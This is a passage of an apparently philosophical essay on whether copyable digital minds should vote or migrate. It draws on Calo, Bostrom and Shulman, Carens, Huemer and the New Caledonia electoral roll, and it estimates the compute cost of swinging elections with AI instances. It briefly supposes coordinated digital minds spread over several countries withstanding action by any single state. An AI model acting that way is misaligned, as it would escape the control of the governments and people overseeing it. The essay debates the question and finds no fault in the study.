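The law professor Ryan Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, calls this conflict the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He borrows from another lawyer, James Boyle, the idea of an artificial intelligence that announces it has become self-aware, a claim that nobody manages to discredit. The machine and its copies then make a series of demands:

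1. The machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". It claims the same right.
2. Copying itself is the only way it knows to reproduce, so it claims a right to make copies.
3. The copies claim that they should count towards representation in Congress.
4. Eventually the copies ask for a path to the vote.

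The machine can copy itself indefinitely, so a state that granted all four demands would lose control of its system of government. Calo asks whether the state should take away the right to copy or the right to take part in democracy. He meant the example partly as a warning to other lawyers. In 2015 he had little confidence that machines would come to think like humans, and he complained that scholars who wrote about conscious machines picked one manageable question and ignored the rest.

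The claim to representation could shift power even if no copy voted. The United States divides the 435 seats in its House of Representatives among the states by population, and it counts children and foreign residents, who cannot vote. Each seat represents roughly 760,000 people. If copies counted as residents, a state that hosted ten million of them could gain about a dozen seats, and its human voters would choose who filled them.

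Calo returned to the problem in The Boston Globe's *Robots need civil rights too* (2017), asking whether an AI that made ten million versions of itself every second should get a vote for each. A minimum voting age would only delay this problem. Stone's blog post *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences* imagines an ambitious seventeen-year-old AI that makes 250 million copies of itself. Eighteen years later, it is 35 and old enough to be president, and all its copies are old enough to vote.

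The problem does not depend on a right to procreate, so it remains even if a critic rejects the first demand. A critic might do so because Oklahoma wanted to sterilise a convicted robber, and a right not to be sterilised need not include a right to have ten million offspring. Bostrom and Shulman reach much the same choice by starting from minds that somebody mass-produces to support a cause. To do this, a political party would need only the ordinary freedom to run software on its own computers.

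### What it would cost to win an election

Suppose that every instance running in a country on election day may vote, and that all copies of one template vote the same way. The cost of overturning a margin of M votes is then about

C = M × k × h × p,

where k is the number of H100-equivalents that each instance needs, h is the number of hours it runs, and p is the price of one H100-equivalent for an hour. The earlier estimate of $15,000 a year, from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, makes p about $1.71.

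The table assumes a margin of 100,000 votes. The middle column allows each instance one hour to start, read the ballot paper and vote. The last column assumes that the state requires five years' residence and that each instance must run for the whole period.

| H100-equivalents per instance (k) | One hour each | Five years each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $1,700 | $75 million |
| 0.1 | $17,000 | $750 million |
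| 1 | $171,000 | $7.5 billion |
| 10 | $1.7 million | $75 billion |
| 100 | $17 million | $750 billion |

Even $17 million is small beside the billions of dollars that American presidential campaigns spend. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000 by an official margin of 537 votes. At one chip per instance, an operator could cover a margin of that size for under $1,000.

Hardware would not be much of an obstacle either, because the instances could vote in shifts. If each needed one chip for an hour, 10,000 chips could run 100,000 voters over a ten-hour polling day. The 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run 17 million.

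A five-year residence requirement makes votes far more expensive, because each copy has to run for 43,800 hours before it can vote. But the last column gives the gross cost, which doesn't subtract what the copies earn. An employer whose 100,000 digital workers earned enough to cover their running costs would pay nothing extra for their votes.

### How many persons are a million copies?

"One person, one vote" applies to persons, so if a million copies were all the same person, they would have one vote between them and the paradox would disappear.

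Philosophers usually approach this question through a thought experiment that Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A surgeon moves each half of a man's brain into a new body, and each half is enough to support his whole mental life. Two people wake up, each with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they would then be the same person as each other, yet one could move to Paris while the other stayed at home. Neither has a better claim to be him than the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity, and one person can be psychologically continuous with two successors.

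This might comfort someone who is about to be copied, but it doesn't reduce the number of voters, because Parfit accepts that there are two people after the operation, whatever their relation to the man who had it.

Someone could hold instead that copies remain one person until they diverge. Two instances that run in step on identical inputs have the same thoughts, so a second vote would not record a different opinion. Bostrom and Shulman believe that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. They also allow that one subject could have the same experience many times, so twice the experience need not mean two persons. But even if copies are one person until they diverge, this reduces the number of voters only briefly, because instances that do useful work soon have different experiences.

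On a rival view, each instance is a separate person from the moment it starts. The philosopher David Lewis went further and held that the man in Parfit's example was two people all along, who shared one body and mind until the operation, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. It seems to follow that the number of people in a mind today depends on how many times somebody copies it next year, which would be a strange basis for allocating votes. Lewis avoided this by counting such people as one while they share everything.

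A set of copies could also be treated as a group whose members hold some rights in common. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we hold a person responsible for what she did decades ago, even if she has changed a great deal. Two instances of one mind can resemble each other more closely than she resembles her earlier self, so they might share responsibilities and also rights, for instance in their intellectual property or reputation. It is less clear that they should share a vote. Business partners own a firm together and still vote separately. If the group had a single vote, its members would need a way to decide how to cast it, and a member who disagreed would have it cast for the side she opposed.

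Existing AI systems are also hard to count, as Derek Shiller's example of the hundred virtual friends showed. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks whether a user is talking to the model, to the hardware that runs it, or to something that lasts only as long as the conversation. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sophie Nelson describe a mind spread over many bodies in constant contact, and argue that there may be no fact about whether it is one person or several, but election officials would still have to decide how many votes it gets.

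A better test for who gets a vote might start from what a vote is for. If a vote gives someone a say in decisions that affect them, an instance should qualify if it can form its own opinion and has something of its own to lose. An instance has something to lose if its operator could delete it while the others kept running, and after a few months of separate work it may well disagree with them. By this test, a million working copies count as a million voters, or close to it.

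### Small differences made on purpose

A legislature could decide to count very similar instances as one voter anyway, for example if they have at least 99 per cent of their memories in common. An operator who wants a million votes could then write a short program that changes a different 2 per cent of each copy's memories. The program might give one copy memories of childhood holidays in Brittany and make another support a different football team, without changing any copy's views on taxes. The rule would not stop the operator, and it would give him a reason to tamper with the memories of beings whose interests count.

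No threshold of this kind divides minds neatly into voters. In a row of 101 instances, each could differ from the next in a different 1 per cent of its memories. Every neighbouring pair would pass the test for being one voter, but the first and last instances would have no memories in common. If officials merged every matching pair, those two would share a single vote. To avoid that, officials would have to divide the row at an arbitrary point.

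The legislature could avoid the tricks with football teams by comparing political opinions instead, but it would then be applying a test to copies that nobody proposes for humans. Many pairs of humans agree about politics, and a married couple who always vote the same way still get a vote each.

### Voting rules for copies

Since counting persons does not solve the problem, some writers propose changing what each person's vote is worth. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, we would amend our constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". For example, a creator might have to share their voting power with their copies. They argue that if we would accept such a rule for ourselves, it may also be acceptable for digital minds.

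Under this rule, if a digital citizen made 999 copies of itself, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could gain votes by copying. But ten years later the copies might have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each would still have only a thousandth of a human citizen's say. Human parents do not give up part of their vote when they have a child, so vote sharing abandons the principle that each person has an equal say.

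Dividing one vote among a citizen's copies also makes votes easy to steal. A thief who made 999 copies of a citizen without permission, and edited the copies' opinions, would take 99.9 per cent of that citizen's vote. The rule also covers only copies of somebody who already has a vote. A company that builds a new template has no vote to divide, so legislators would have to decide how many votes each new design brought with it. If they settled on one vote per design, the company could gain more votes by producing more designs.

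Another proposal is to discount votes for similarity. Statisticians have a formula for how much independent information a group of correlated answers contains, and legislators could use it to weight votes. If n voters have an average correlation of r between their votes, where 0 means that they vote independently and 1 means that they always vote alike, the group would receive

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

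votes. A million copies that always agreed would have one vote. With a correlation of 0.01, they would have about a hundred.

The best argument for discounting copies' votes assumes that voting helps a society find good answers. *Against Bot Democracy* explains that other people's considered beliefs give us a reason to rethink our own because they reached those beliefs independently. Suppose each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right about some question. A majority of 1,001 independent voters will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but 1,001 copies that always agree will be right only 55 per cent of the time, because the extra thousand add no information.

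The philosopher Jeff Sebo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez in *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, asks whether we vote to collect diverse perspectives or to add up everyone's preferences. If we vote to add up preferences, it does not matter that many minds reason in the same way. If a million copies all stand to lose their hardware, each has its own stake in the result, even though they all make the same argument.

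If officials applied the discount to humans too, a million party members whose votes had a correlation of 0.5 would together receive about two votes. If officials applied it only to digital minds, they would need a reason other than correlation for treating the two groups differently. Either way, the rule gives up the principle that a citizen's vote is worth the same whatever she thinks and however many people agree with her. It would also be hard to reconcile with the secret ballot, because officials could not measure how similarly instances voted without linking their ballots or inspecting their minds.

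The simplest rule is to give copies no vote. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came to exist. But they don't infer that both must have the same legal rights. They suggest that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them. This is a reasonable way to deter the person who makes the copies, but it takes rights away from the copies, who committed no offence.

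Denying copies the vote would also make political rights depend on a file's history. To move a mind from one computer to another, an operator writes a copy to the new machine and erases the old one, so a digital citizen could lose its vote by changing computers. More seriously, denying copies the vote would conflict with the principle that people who must obey the law should have a share in making it, which has strong defenders in the case of human immigrants.

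### Residents who never get a vote

Michael Walzer defended the right of political communities to choose whom they admit. But in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he condemned how countries such as West Germany treated their guest workers, who did essential jobs and lived under the country's laws with little prospect of citizenship. He compared them to the metics of ancient Athens, resident foreigners whom the citizens ruled but never admitted to citizenship. Walzer considered such rule a form of tyranny. He argued that a state may decline to let workers in, but once it lets them live and work there, it must offer them a path to citizenship.

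Joseph Carens rejects the closed borders that Walzer accepts, but they agree that a state may make newcomers wait for the vote, though not forever. In *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013), Carens argues that people become members of a society by living in it. Their claim to citizenship grows stronger over the years, and eventually it no longer depends on anything else about them.

One reply is that newcomers can influence politics without voting. Ceva and Mazzola (2026), in *Why Voting Rights Matter*, accept that protest and activism are important but deny that either can replace the vote. In their account, democratic voters hold authority over one another. Each helps make rules that bind the others and must answer to them for how she uses that power. A resident without a vote is bound by the rules but is not one of the people who jointly make them.

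Ceva and Mazzola want anyone who argues against giving migrants the vote to recognise what exclusion sacrifices, though they don't conclude that every migrant must have the vote. One argument they review is that someone who has just arrived and knows neither the language nor the parties may be unable to cast a meaningful vote. This worry about competence weakens as human migrants settle in, and it never applies to copies of a well-taught template. For copies, that leaves only the worry about numbers. Ceva and Mazzola accept that a large and sudden influx of new voters might disrupt a people's control over its own future, and they cite Michael Dummett's worry about swamping as the extreme case.

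Walzer's position therefore lets incumbents control how many newcomers enter, and by extension perhaps how many minds anyone creates, but it forbids them to fill their offices with digital workers who can never vote. They also could not get around this by replacing each instance before it had lived there long enough to qualify for a vote. West Germany at first planned to rotate its guest workers in much the same way, so that few would stay long enough to have a claim. The country would then always have had a class of workers without votes, even if no single worker stayed in it for long.

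### New Caledonia's frozen roll

France has kept long-term residents of New Caledonia off an electoral roll to protect other residents from being outvoted. New Caledonia is a French territory in the South Pacific with about 260,000 inhabitants, around two-fifths of whom are Kanak, the indigenous people. Settlement made the Kanak a minority, and some French leaders wanted that result. In a 1972 letter, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer recommended mass immigration of French citizens, arguing that only a majority from outside the Pacific would prevent a nationalist claim by the indigenous people.

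After violent conflict in the 1980s, the two sides and the French government signed the Nouméa Accord of 1998. It promised a gradual transfer of power to the territory and limited who could vote in elections for its provincial assemblies, which supply the members of its Congress. At first, French courts interpreted the limit as a ten-year residence requirement. A French citizen named Py, who had arrived in 1995 and could not register to vote in these elections, complained to the European Court of Human Rights.

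In *Py v. France* (2005), the Court found no violation of the right to free elections. It said that ten years might seem disproportionate, but accepted the requirement because of the territory's troubled history and transitional status.

Two years later France froze the electoral roll, replacing the long wait that the Court had approved. According to Boursorama's *Provinciales en Nouvelle-Calédonie*, the roll was now broadly limited to people who had registered before 1998 or already had ten years' residence by then, and their descendants. French citizens who settled after 1998 could not vote in provincial elections however long they stayed, although they kept their vote in national ones.

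In 2024 the French government tried to open New Caledonia's local electorate to every French resident who had lived there for ten years, without agreement in the territory. Supporters of independence saw this as an attempt to marginalise the Kanak. Months of violence followed, killing 14 people and causing several billion euros of damage, according to Boursorama's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026).

In July 2025, party leaders drafted a wider settlement at Bougival, near Paris, that would also have opened the electoral roll. The main independence coalition opposed it. On 2 April 2026, the National Assembly rejected the bill without a debate by 190 votes to 107 (Devpolicy Blog, *After Bougival*, 2026).

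Parliament then passed a much smaller change by 386 votes to 127 (El Baghouani, *France : le Parlement adopte l’élargissement du corps électoral en Nouvelle-Calédonie*, 2026). It extended the electorate to people who were born in the territory but had not qualified under the old rule. The Constitutional Council approved the law on 28 May, and Nouvelle-Calédonie La 1ère's *Élections provinciales 2026 en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) put the number of new voters at 10,575. Neither camp had liked the plan. Emmanuel Tjibaou, who supports independence, wanted any widening of the electorate to be part of a general agreement, while the loyalist Nicolas Metzdorf thought the plan was a half-measure.

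In New Caledonia's elections of 28 June, parties that favour independence won 26 of the 54 seats in Congress and the pro-France bloc won 24. The loyalist Virginie Ruffenach became president of Congress by 28 votes to 26 only because a small party with four seats backed her (Decloitre, 2026, *Pro-France Virginie Ruffenach elected New Caledonia Congress president*). In July the parties still had no date for talks with the French government on the territory's future.

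According to Conflits' *Nouvelle-Calédonie : bilan des élections provinciales* (2026), an article hostile to the restriction, nearly 30,000 settled French citizens remain off the electoral roll, almost three times as many as the new law added. The roll has about 192,000 voters, and the two sides are so evenly matched that the excluded citizens' votes could decide who governs.

The case gives incumbents some support, because a human-rights court accepted that a people's history can justify making newcomers wait much longer than usual to vote. But the Court relied on circumstances that humans in general could not cite against digital minds. Colonisation had made the Kanak a minority, and the arrangement was supposed to last only until the territory had decided its future. That transition has now run for 28 years, and for much of that time the rule excluded people born there who had no other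 home. Instances started inside the country would be in the same position from their first day.

### When being outvoted is a wrong

Losing a vote does not ordinarily wrong the loser. She had the same say as everyone else, keeps her basic rights, and can try to change people's minds before the next election. The winners also have to live under the laws they voted for. Ceva and Mazzola treat this as essential, because democratic voters hold power only over people who hold the same power over them. If immigrants become citizens and their votes tip an election against the old majority, nobody has cheated it.

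By contrast, the instances that run for an hour on election day help to choose a tax that humans will pay for years. They exercise authority over people who will never have any over them, because the instances no longer exist by the evening. The same complaint applies, less strongly, to long-lived instances that vote on matters such as hospitals, which affect humans but hardly affect the instances.

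It also matters who put the majority together. An operator who chooses a template for its opinions and runs a million copies has in effect voted a million times, even if every copy sincerely holds those opinions. Messmer's plan for New Caledonia and the Hoover critic's example of Russia filling Ukraine with settlers before a referendum share this fault, because in each case someone deliberately chose the voters to get the result. Whoever does this is responsible for the wrong, and the copies may be as innocent of it as a settler's children.

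Humans might also never win another election. A defeated party usually hopes to persuade a few per cent of voters to switch. But an argument that fails to persuade one copy is likely to fail with the rest for the same reason, so a large bloc of copies might not switch at all. Minorities in countries with a fixed ethnic majority already complain of this, even where every vote counts equally. Some of those countries give minorities guaranteed seats or regional self-government while keeping equal votes.

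Now suppose there are none of these faults. Many different people and companies have created digital minds, from many templates. The minds have lived in the country for years, obey its laws, and disagree about politics as much as humans do. One year they outnumber the humans, and a majority that includes most of them votes to cut human pensions. Sebo says in *Jeff Sebo on digital minds* that a majority of like-minded beings might be as worrying as any tyranny of the majority, but that on our current understanding of democracy its preferences should perhaps still decide. A majority this varied has a stronger claim to decide. The pensioners have lost money they were counting on, but it is hard to name anyone who has wronged them by voting. To prevent this without permanently denying some residents the vote, humans needed to act before so many of the new voters existed.

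## Limiting the making of copies instead of the entry of persons

Humans could avoid becoming a minority if the law limited how many digital minds anyone may create. A defender of open borders might accept such a law because it seems to turn nobody away. The copies it prevents do not exist yet, and the border could stay open to every existing mind.

Most human societies do the opposite. They limit immigration but let citizens have as many children as they like, although children are also newcomers who will one day vote. Before recommending limits on creating digital minds, we need to know why most people reject limits on having children.

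### Newcomers by birth

Meijers (2022), in *Migrants by plane and migrants by stork*, reports that about 750,000 babies and about 110,000 outsiders become French citizens each year. In Japan the figures are 840,000 and 8,000. The babies receive citizenship without any official check on whether they will work hard or respect the constitution.

In *Debate: Immigrants and Newcomers by Birth*, Brezger and Cassee (2016) use this contrast against statists, the philosophers who defend a state's right to exclude migrants. In *The Right to Exclude Immigrants Does Not Imply the Right to Exclude Newcomers by Birth*, Carnes (2018) sets out the arguments that Brezger and Cassee criticise. Christopher Heath Wellman argues that people may choose whom they associate with, and that citizens may do so together. Michael Blake argues that people may refuse new obligations, and that each newcomer would oblige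 them to protect one more person's rights. Ryan Pevnick argues that citizens own the institutions they have built and maintained.

But a newborn has built nothing, needs protection, and arrives without the other citizens' agreement. Each argument therefore seems to imply that a state may deny citizenship to its citizens' children as long as another country takes them in, which most people find unacceptable.

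Brezger and Cassee's objection concerns children who have already been born. Meijers also considers limits on births. He assumes that a possible child is not wronged if nobody conceives it, whereas a migrant who is refused may lose a great deal. If a state must have fewer newcomers, this comparison favours limiting births over turning migrants away. A defender of open borders would use the same reasoning about copies, though few people accept its conclusion for humans.

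The usual explanation is that limits on births wrong the parents. Blake thinks that his friends' right to control their own bodies matters more than his wish to avoid obligations to their children. Carnes adds that raising a family is central to most people's idea of a good life, and that a new child places comparatively little burden on everyone else. He sets aside cases such as severe overpopulation, where births might burden others heavily. Meijers doubts that preventing births is always worse than preventing entry. He notes that thousands of people die trying to cross the Mediterranean, whereas improving the position of girls and women lowers birth rates without forcing anyone.

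None of these arguments supports letting a company start a million instances. A limit on copying would not interfere with anyone's body or family, and a million newcomers could burden others very heavily.

Carnes argues that excluding a newborn is wrong because of what it does to the parents. He accepts that a state may therefore exclude a newborn whose parents agree, provided that another country takes the child, and he compares this to international adoption. Meijers objects that an unwanted child would then have no special claim on the country where it was born. Most copies made for profit would be in that child's position, since their makers want workers rather than relatives.

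Another defence of statism does not extend to copies either. Luara Ferracioli (2018), in *Citizenship for Children*, argues that a self-determining state can still have a duty to include children born on its territory. As Meijers explains her view, children need adults to make decisions for them, and parents and the state can only do this properly together. A copy starts as an adult, so it does not need others to make its decisions.

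A state that let companies create millions of minds and then refused to accept them as members would have a large population with no claim on anyone. It could avoid this by applying a limit on copies before companies start running them.

### Slow births and basic rights

The critic who wrote for the Hoover Institution gives two reasons why citizens may resist immigration even though they cannot resist the next generation. First, children replace their parents over many decades and usually grow up with much the same preferences and identity. Second, citizens have children by exercising a basic right to form a family, whereas unwanted immigration happens without their consent.

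Meijers would question the first reason. He suspects, though he calls this speculative, that some changes from within a society have altered its culture more than waves of migration have. His examples include the loss of religious belief and new attitudes to same-sex marriage. Huemer would question the second reason, because a citizen who hires a migrant or rents a room to one is also exercising a right.

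Both reasons apply differently when newcomers are copies. Copying is not gradual, but a copy of a well-taught template might resemble the incumbents more closely than their own grandchildren do. Such copies would be as acceptable as births if resemblance is what makes births acceptable, but not if the slow pace of births matters too. Whether copying exercises a basic right depends on who does it. A company that adds workers is not forming a family, but a digital mind that copies itself might be.

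### A baby every few minutes

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could reproduce as fast as digital minds can be copied, by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor that produces a baby every few minutes. They think societies would probably restrict how fast anyone could reproduce, because otherwise a few people would have enormous numbers of children they could not support and would soon bankrupt any welfare system.

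A reactor making one baby every five minutes would produce about 105,000 a year, and seven reactors would almost match all the births in France. Couples may have as many children as they like, but few people would say that this gives a reactor's owner the right to run it day and night. Couples have that freedom under conditions that the reactor removes.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that parents might have to post a bond, a deposit large enough to meet their children's needs, or that the state might issue a fixed number of permits.

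A bond for a digital mind would have to last as long as the mind does, which could be indefinitely. If an instance costs *c* a year to run and the deposit earns interest at a rate *r*, the bond must be at least

B = c/r.

At the earlier estimate of $15,000 a year for one AI chip, and at 3 per cent interest, the bond is $500,000 per instance if each instance needs its own chip. If a hundred instances can share a chip, each costs $150 a year and needs a bond of $5,000. A company could then create a million permanent residents for a deposit of $5 billion, and might get the money back once they could support themselves. So a bond protects public funds, but it does little to stop somebody rich from swaying elections. Permits protect both, because the state chooses how many to issue.

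As with voting rules, Shulman and Bostrom would apply these limits to digital minds if we would accept them for humans who could reproduce as fast. This test stops humans from inventing rules that they would never tolerate themselves. But a society can accept unjust rules, as Oklahoma's law on sterilising criminals shows, so the rule must be one that the people under it could reasonably accept. The imagined humans should also have no other way to have children, because a digital mind may have no alternative to copying. Someone who can have a baby in the ordinary way loses little if the state bans reactors.

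### What equal status requires

Shulman and Bostrom pair their test with two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under these principles, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of (substrate non-discrimination) or only in how they came to exist (ontogeny non-discrimination). A brain emulation would therefore have the same moral status as the person it was copied from, and so would every further copy.

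Bostrom and Shulman note possible exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren thought that relationships can raise a being's status, so that a pet or a human baby counts for more than its mental abilities alone would justify. Her view doesn't support ranking digital minds lower, because it holds that relationships can only add to a being's status. It might even raise the status of a digital mind that a family loves.

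Equal status also does not require equal treatment in everything. A doctor with one dose of a life-saving drug may give it to a young patient instead of an old one, because the young patient has more to gain. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may likewise need different rules on reproduction because they are much easier to copy.

The principles therefore allow a limit on copying but restrict the reasons for it. A legislature may limit copies because digital minds can multiply in an afternoon, but not on the ground that machines matter less. It could apply the law to anyone who reproduced that fast, including humans who used reactors to do so. Some digital minds may also differ from humans in ways that matter morally, and the principles do not cover how to treat those. They do cover close copies of human minds, so the makers of such copies could not excuse harsh treatment by claiming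 that the minds were too strange to judge.

### When copying is having children

A digital mind might regard its copies as its children and want to start a family. A legal limit on copying would then frustrate somebody who already exists, so the state would need a good enough reason to override Huemer's presumption against harmful coercion.

The strength of a mind's claim to copy itself depends partly on whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person. If it is a new person, copying resembles having a child. If it is the same person, copying is more like doing two things at once, and a limit interferes with how someone lives her own life. People value both freedoms, but neither clearly includes a right to make a million copies.

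The reasons for protecting human parents also support letting digital minds make a few copies of themselves. If family life matters because it is part of a good life, one or two copies may be enough, and they would place little burden on other people. A total ban would be hard to defend by Shulman and Bostrom's test, because humans who could have children only by reactor would surely expect to be allowed some.

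But the state could not give everyone the same permitted number of children or copies. Suppose the law let every person, human or digital, have two. Among humans this would keep the population roughly steady, because a generation takes about thirty years to grow up and have children, and old people die. A copy is an adult at once, so a digital mind could make two copies, each of which could make two more, and after twenty generations there would be over two million digital minds. At the earlier guess of 17 minutes per copy, this would take less than twelve hours.

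A workable rule would have to limit how fast a family grows. If each digital mind could make one copy every thirty years, and each copy had to wait thirty years before making its own, their number would double every thirty years even if none died. At that rate, a million digital minds would take about 390 years to match today's human population. This rule would allow digital minds to have families while giving societies centuries to adapt.

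Companies might still exploit an exception for parents. An operator could find or design a mind that sincerely wanted a great many children, then claim to be helping it reproduce. To prevent this, the rule would have to give each mind the same small allowance, however strongly it wanted more. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that firms and states that make digital minds may lack the instincts that lead most parents to care for their children. They want rules on reproduction partly to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would go badly. That reason would apply even if the new minds posed no threat to incumbents.

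To enforce any limit, the state would have to know what runs on private computers, as Bostrom and Shulman accept. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a machine, report any crime and then forget everything else it saw. A company could reasonably accept this in its data centre, but for a digital mind, the machine being searched holds its memories and private thoughts. Blake's argument about control of one's own body then has some force, and a state might do better to count instances from outside, for instance by their use of electricity and chips, before searching any of them.

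### Minds that would not want independence

Governments could also limit the kinds of minds that anyone may create. One proposal is to create no digital minds that want self-determination. Such minds would object to being property, and would want pay and a say in how they were governed. If operators made only minds that were happy to serve, few would ask to start families, move abroad or vote.

A limit on making copies would usually turn away nobody who already existed, but brain emulations are an important exception. Bostrom and Shulman think that emulation can count as survival for the person emulated, much like waking from a coma. An emulation of an ordinary woman would want the freedoms that she wanted, so a ban on making minds that want independence would cover it. If Bostrom and Shulman are right, that ban could stop a dying woman from surviving as an emulation. She exists before the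 ban applies to her and could die because of it, so she is in the same position as Marvin, the hungry man whom Sam kept from the market.

The minds that the rule permitted would also raise a problem. If someone bred human beings who enjoyed being property, their enjoyment would not excuse him. A lack of interest in politics doesn't remove a claim to political rights either. Many citizens never vote, but few people would say that the state may therefore take away their right to do so.

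If the servants can learn, they might also come to value independence, perhaps after years of working with humans who prize their own. They would then want what the rule was supposed to keep them from wanting. Since they would already exist, the state could not answer their request by saying that nobody should have made them.

### A digital mind that asks to move

An instance already running abroad might ask to move, to escape an operator who mistreats it or to find better work. Its arrival adds nobody to the world's population, so a limit on making copies gives the receiving country no reason to refuse, and a defender of open borders has to support admitting it.

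Moving a digital mind means copying it and erasing the original, which Bostrom and Shulman think can count as survival and need not be objectionable if the mind consents. A limit on copies that treated every new file as a new person would stop digital minds from travelling. The state should instead count running instances, and treat one that stops in one place and starts in another as the same resident.

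The operator would need to pause the original before starting the copy. If both ran, they would begin to diverge, and erasing the original might kill someone. Even if the operator paused it first, the receiving country could not easily tell whether he had kept a spare on a disconnected disk, which he could start the next day and send too. To tell moves from copies, officials would need inspectors in the country of departure, and therefore its government's help.

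### Two countries with different rules

Suppose a country called Norland lets anyone make as many digital minds as they like. Its neighbour Sudland lets operators start only 10,000 a year but has open borders. Operators in Norland start ten million instances, and all of them apply to live in Sudland.

Sudland's limit on creation does not cover copies made in Norland. These copies already exist, and each has as good a claim to enter as any other migrant of equal moral status. Under the ontogeny principle, being mass-produced does not lower their moral status. If Sudland refuses them entry, it no longer has open borders. But if it admits them, its limit achieves almost nothing, because an operator who wants more workers in Sudland can make them in Norland and send them across within the hour.

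Sudland could admit the instances but forbid anyone to rent them hardware. This would be like letting a migrant in but forbidding every landlord to rent her a room. Huemer's Marvin would be just as hungry if Sam let him reach the market but stopped the traders from selling him bread.

Meijers discusses a similar problem with births. Some philosophers argue that each state should take responsibility for its own population size, and that a state with no control over entry would have to absorb other states' growth. He concludes that a state that limits its own population by acceptable means can consistently refuse migrants to stop other states from shifting the burden of their growth onto it. But it must also meet its duties to the rest of the world. A rich country that helps to keep other countries poor, or supports governments that oppress women, contributes to high birth rates and cannot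 fairly complain about them.

This argument has a weak factual basis for human migrants. Meijers cites evidence that migrants to rich countries gradually adopt the lower birth rates there, and that these habits spread back to the countries they left, so migration may slow world population growth. Admitting copies would probably increase their number, because operators would have a reason to make more if Sudland admitted every instance that applied. The case for refusing entry is therefore stronger for copies than for humans.

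Meijers's conditions would still apply. Sudland could not fairly complain about Norland's copies if its own companies owned Norland's data centres or hired the copies to work remotely. Sudland would also be inconsistent if it subsidised digital workers at home while turning foreign ones away because there were too many. Meijers makes the same complaint about states that refuse migrants because of their numbers while encouraging their own citizens to have more babies.

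Even if Sudland met every condition, the argument would only justify closing its border. The closure would burden the instances, people who had no say in how many others Norland's operators made. Sudland might try to avoid this by announcing that, after a deadline, it would admit only minds made under a permit. If operators believed the announcement, they would have no reason to make minds for export. But some operator would probably test it by making instances after the deadline, and they would be as real as any made earlier.

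None of this would arise if Norland adopted Sudland's limit. If every country kept to it, operators could not make minds in one place to send to another, and all borders could stay open to existing minds. But such an agreement would be hard to maintain, because any country that left it could gain a huge workforce. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that tightly coordinated groups of minds spread over several countries could withstand action by any single state.

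Countries that made AI chips might refuse to sell them to anyone outside the agreement. This would slow copying in a country like Norland, but it would not remove the minds already running there. Sudland's government would still have to decide whether it may use force to keep out peaceful newcomers because there are so many of them, which is the question the swamping objection raised about human migrants.

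## Replies that hold whatever the numbers

Some defenses of open borders do not depend on predicting how many newcomers will come, how fast they will arrive or how well they will fit in. Carens and Huemer allow a state to limit entry if the harm becomes severe enough. Other writers accept that newcomers may overwhelm a country and support open borders anyway, or rely on a constitution to protect the people who are outnumbered. None of these positions requires the number of newcomers to be small, so copying might not affect them.

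### When order breaks down

When Carens set out the public-order proviso in 1987, he thought that if a country like the United States opened its borders, so many people might come from poor countries that some restrictions would probably be justified, even if none of the newcomers threatened national security or democratic values.

Carens attaches conditions to the proviso. A state may turn away only as many people as order requires. People whose governments deny them basic liberties should be admitted before people who want a better income. Citizens may not create the emergency by threatening to riot, because rioting against others for using a legitimate freedom is unjust. Carens states this last condition for an ideal world in which people try to act justly, so it is less clear how far it binds a real government that expects riots. He also rules out restrictions meant to protect citizens'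 incomes, or to preserve their culture when liberal democratic values are safe.

Carens's *Open Borders and the Claims of Community*, a draft chapter for a book on open borders, considers threats to national security, democratic values and public order. In another essay, quoted by Open Borders, he says that a state must admit as many people as it can "without jeopardizing national security, public order and the maintenance of liberal institutions". He drew on that essay when he made the case for open borders in *The Ethics of Immigration* (2013).

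If digital minds outvote humans on pensions and everyone obeys the new law, public order has not broken down. But if the new majority cancelled the next election or took away humans' basic rights, liberal institutions would be gone. The later essay's wording would let a state limit entry to prevent that, but the state would need good evidence of what the newcomers would do with a majority. Carens is wary of such predictions because people once made them about Catholic and Jewish immigrants from Europe, and about all Asians and Africans. The evidence might be better for copies, since officials could study one template before admitting a million instances of it, though a mind's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it will behave.

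Poverty is a harder case. Carens excludes economic reasons for limiting entry because he ranks liberty above economic gain. But starving people cannot make much use of their liberties, and a country with millions of them would probably not stay orderly. The proviso therefore seems to cover a basic income that falls below what a human needs to live, but not an ordinary defeat at the polls.

### An emergency without an end

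Huemer allows an exception too. In his 2010 article, he discusses the political theorist Brian Barry's prediction that a billion immigrants would come to the United States, with disastrous results. Huemer writes that nobody knows what open borders would do, and that a disaster on this scale might outweigh the migrants' rights.

*Anomaly v Huemer on Immigration* (Philosophy, et cetera, 2017) quotes Huemer's remedy, which is to increase immigration gradually. The United States might admit a million more people each year until everyone who wanted to come had done so, or until serious harm appeared. If harm appeared, it could freeze the number or lower it. Huemer hopes and believes that everyone who wanted to come would be able to do so without serious harm.

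Huemer's plan resembles Julian Simon's steps and has the same weakness when minds can be copied, because the demand may never run out. If large numbers do serious harm, the plan ends in a freeze that must last as long as the danger.

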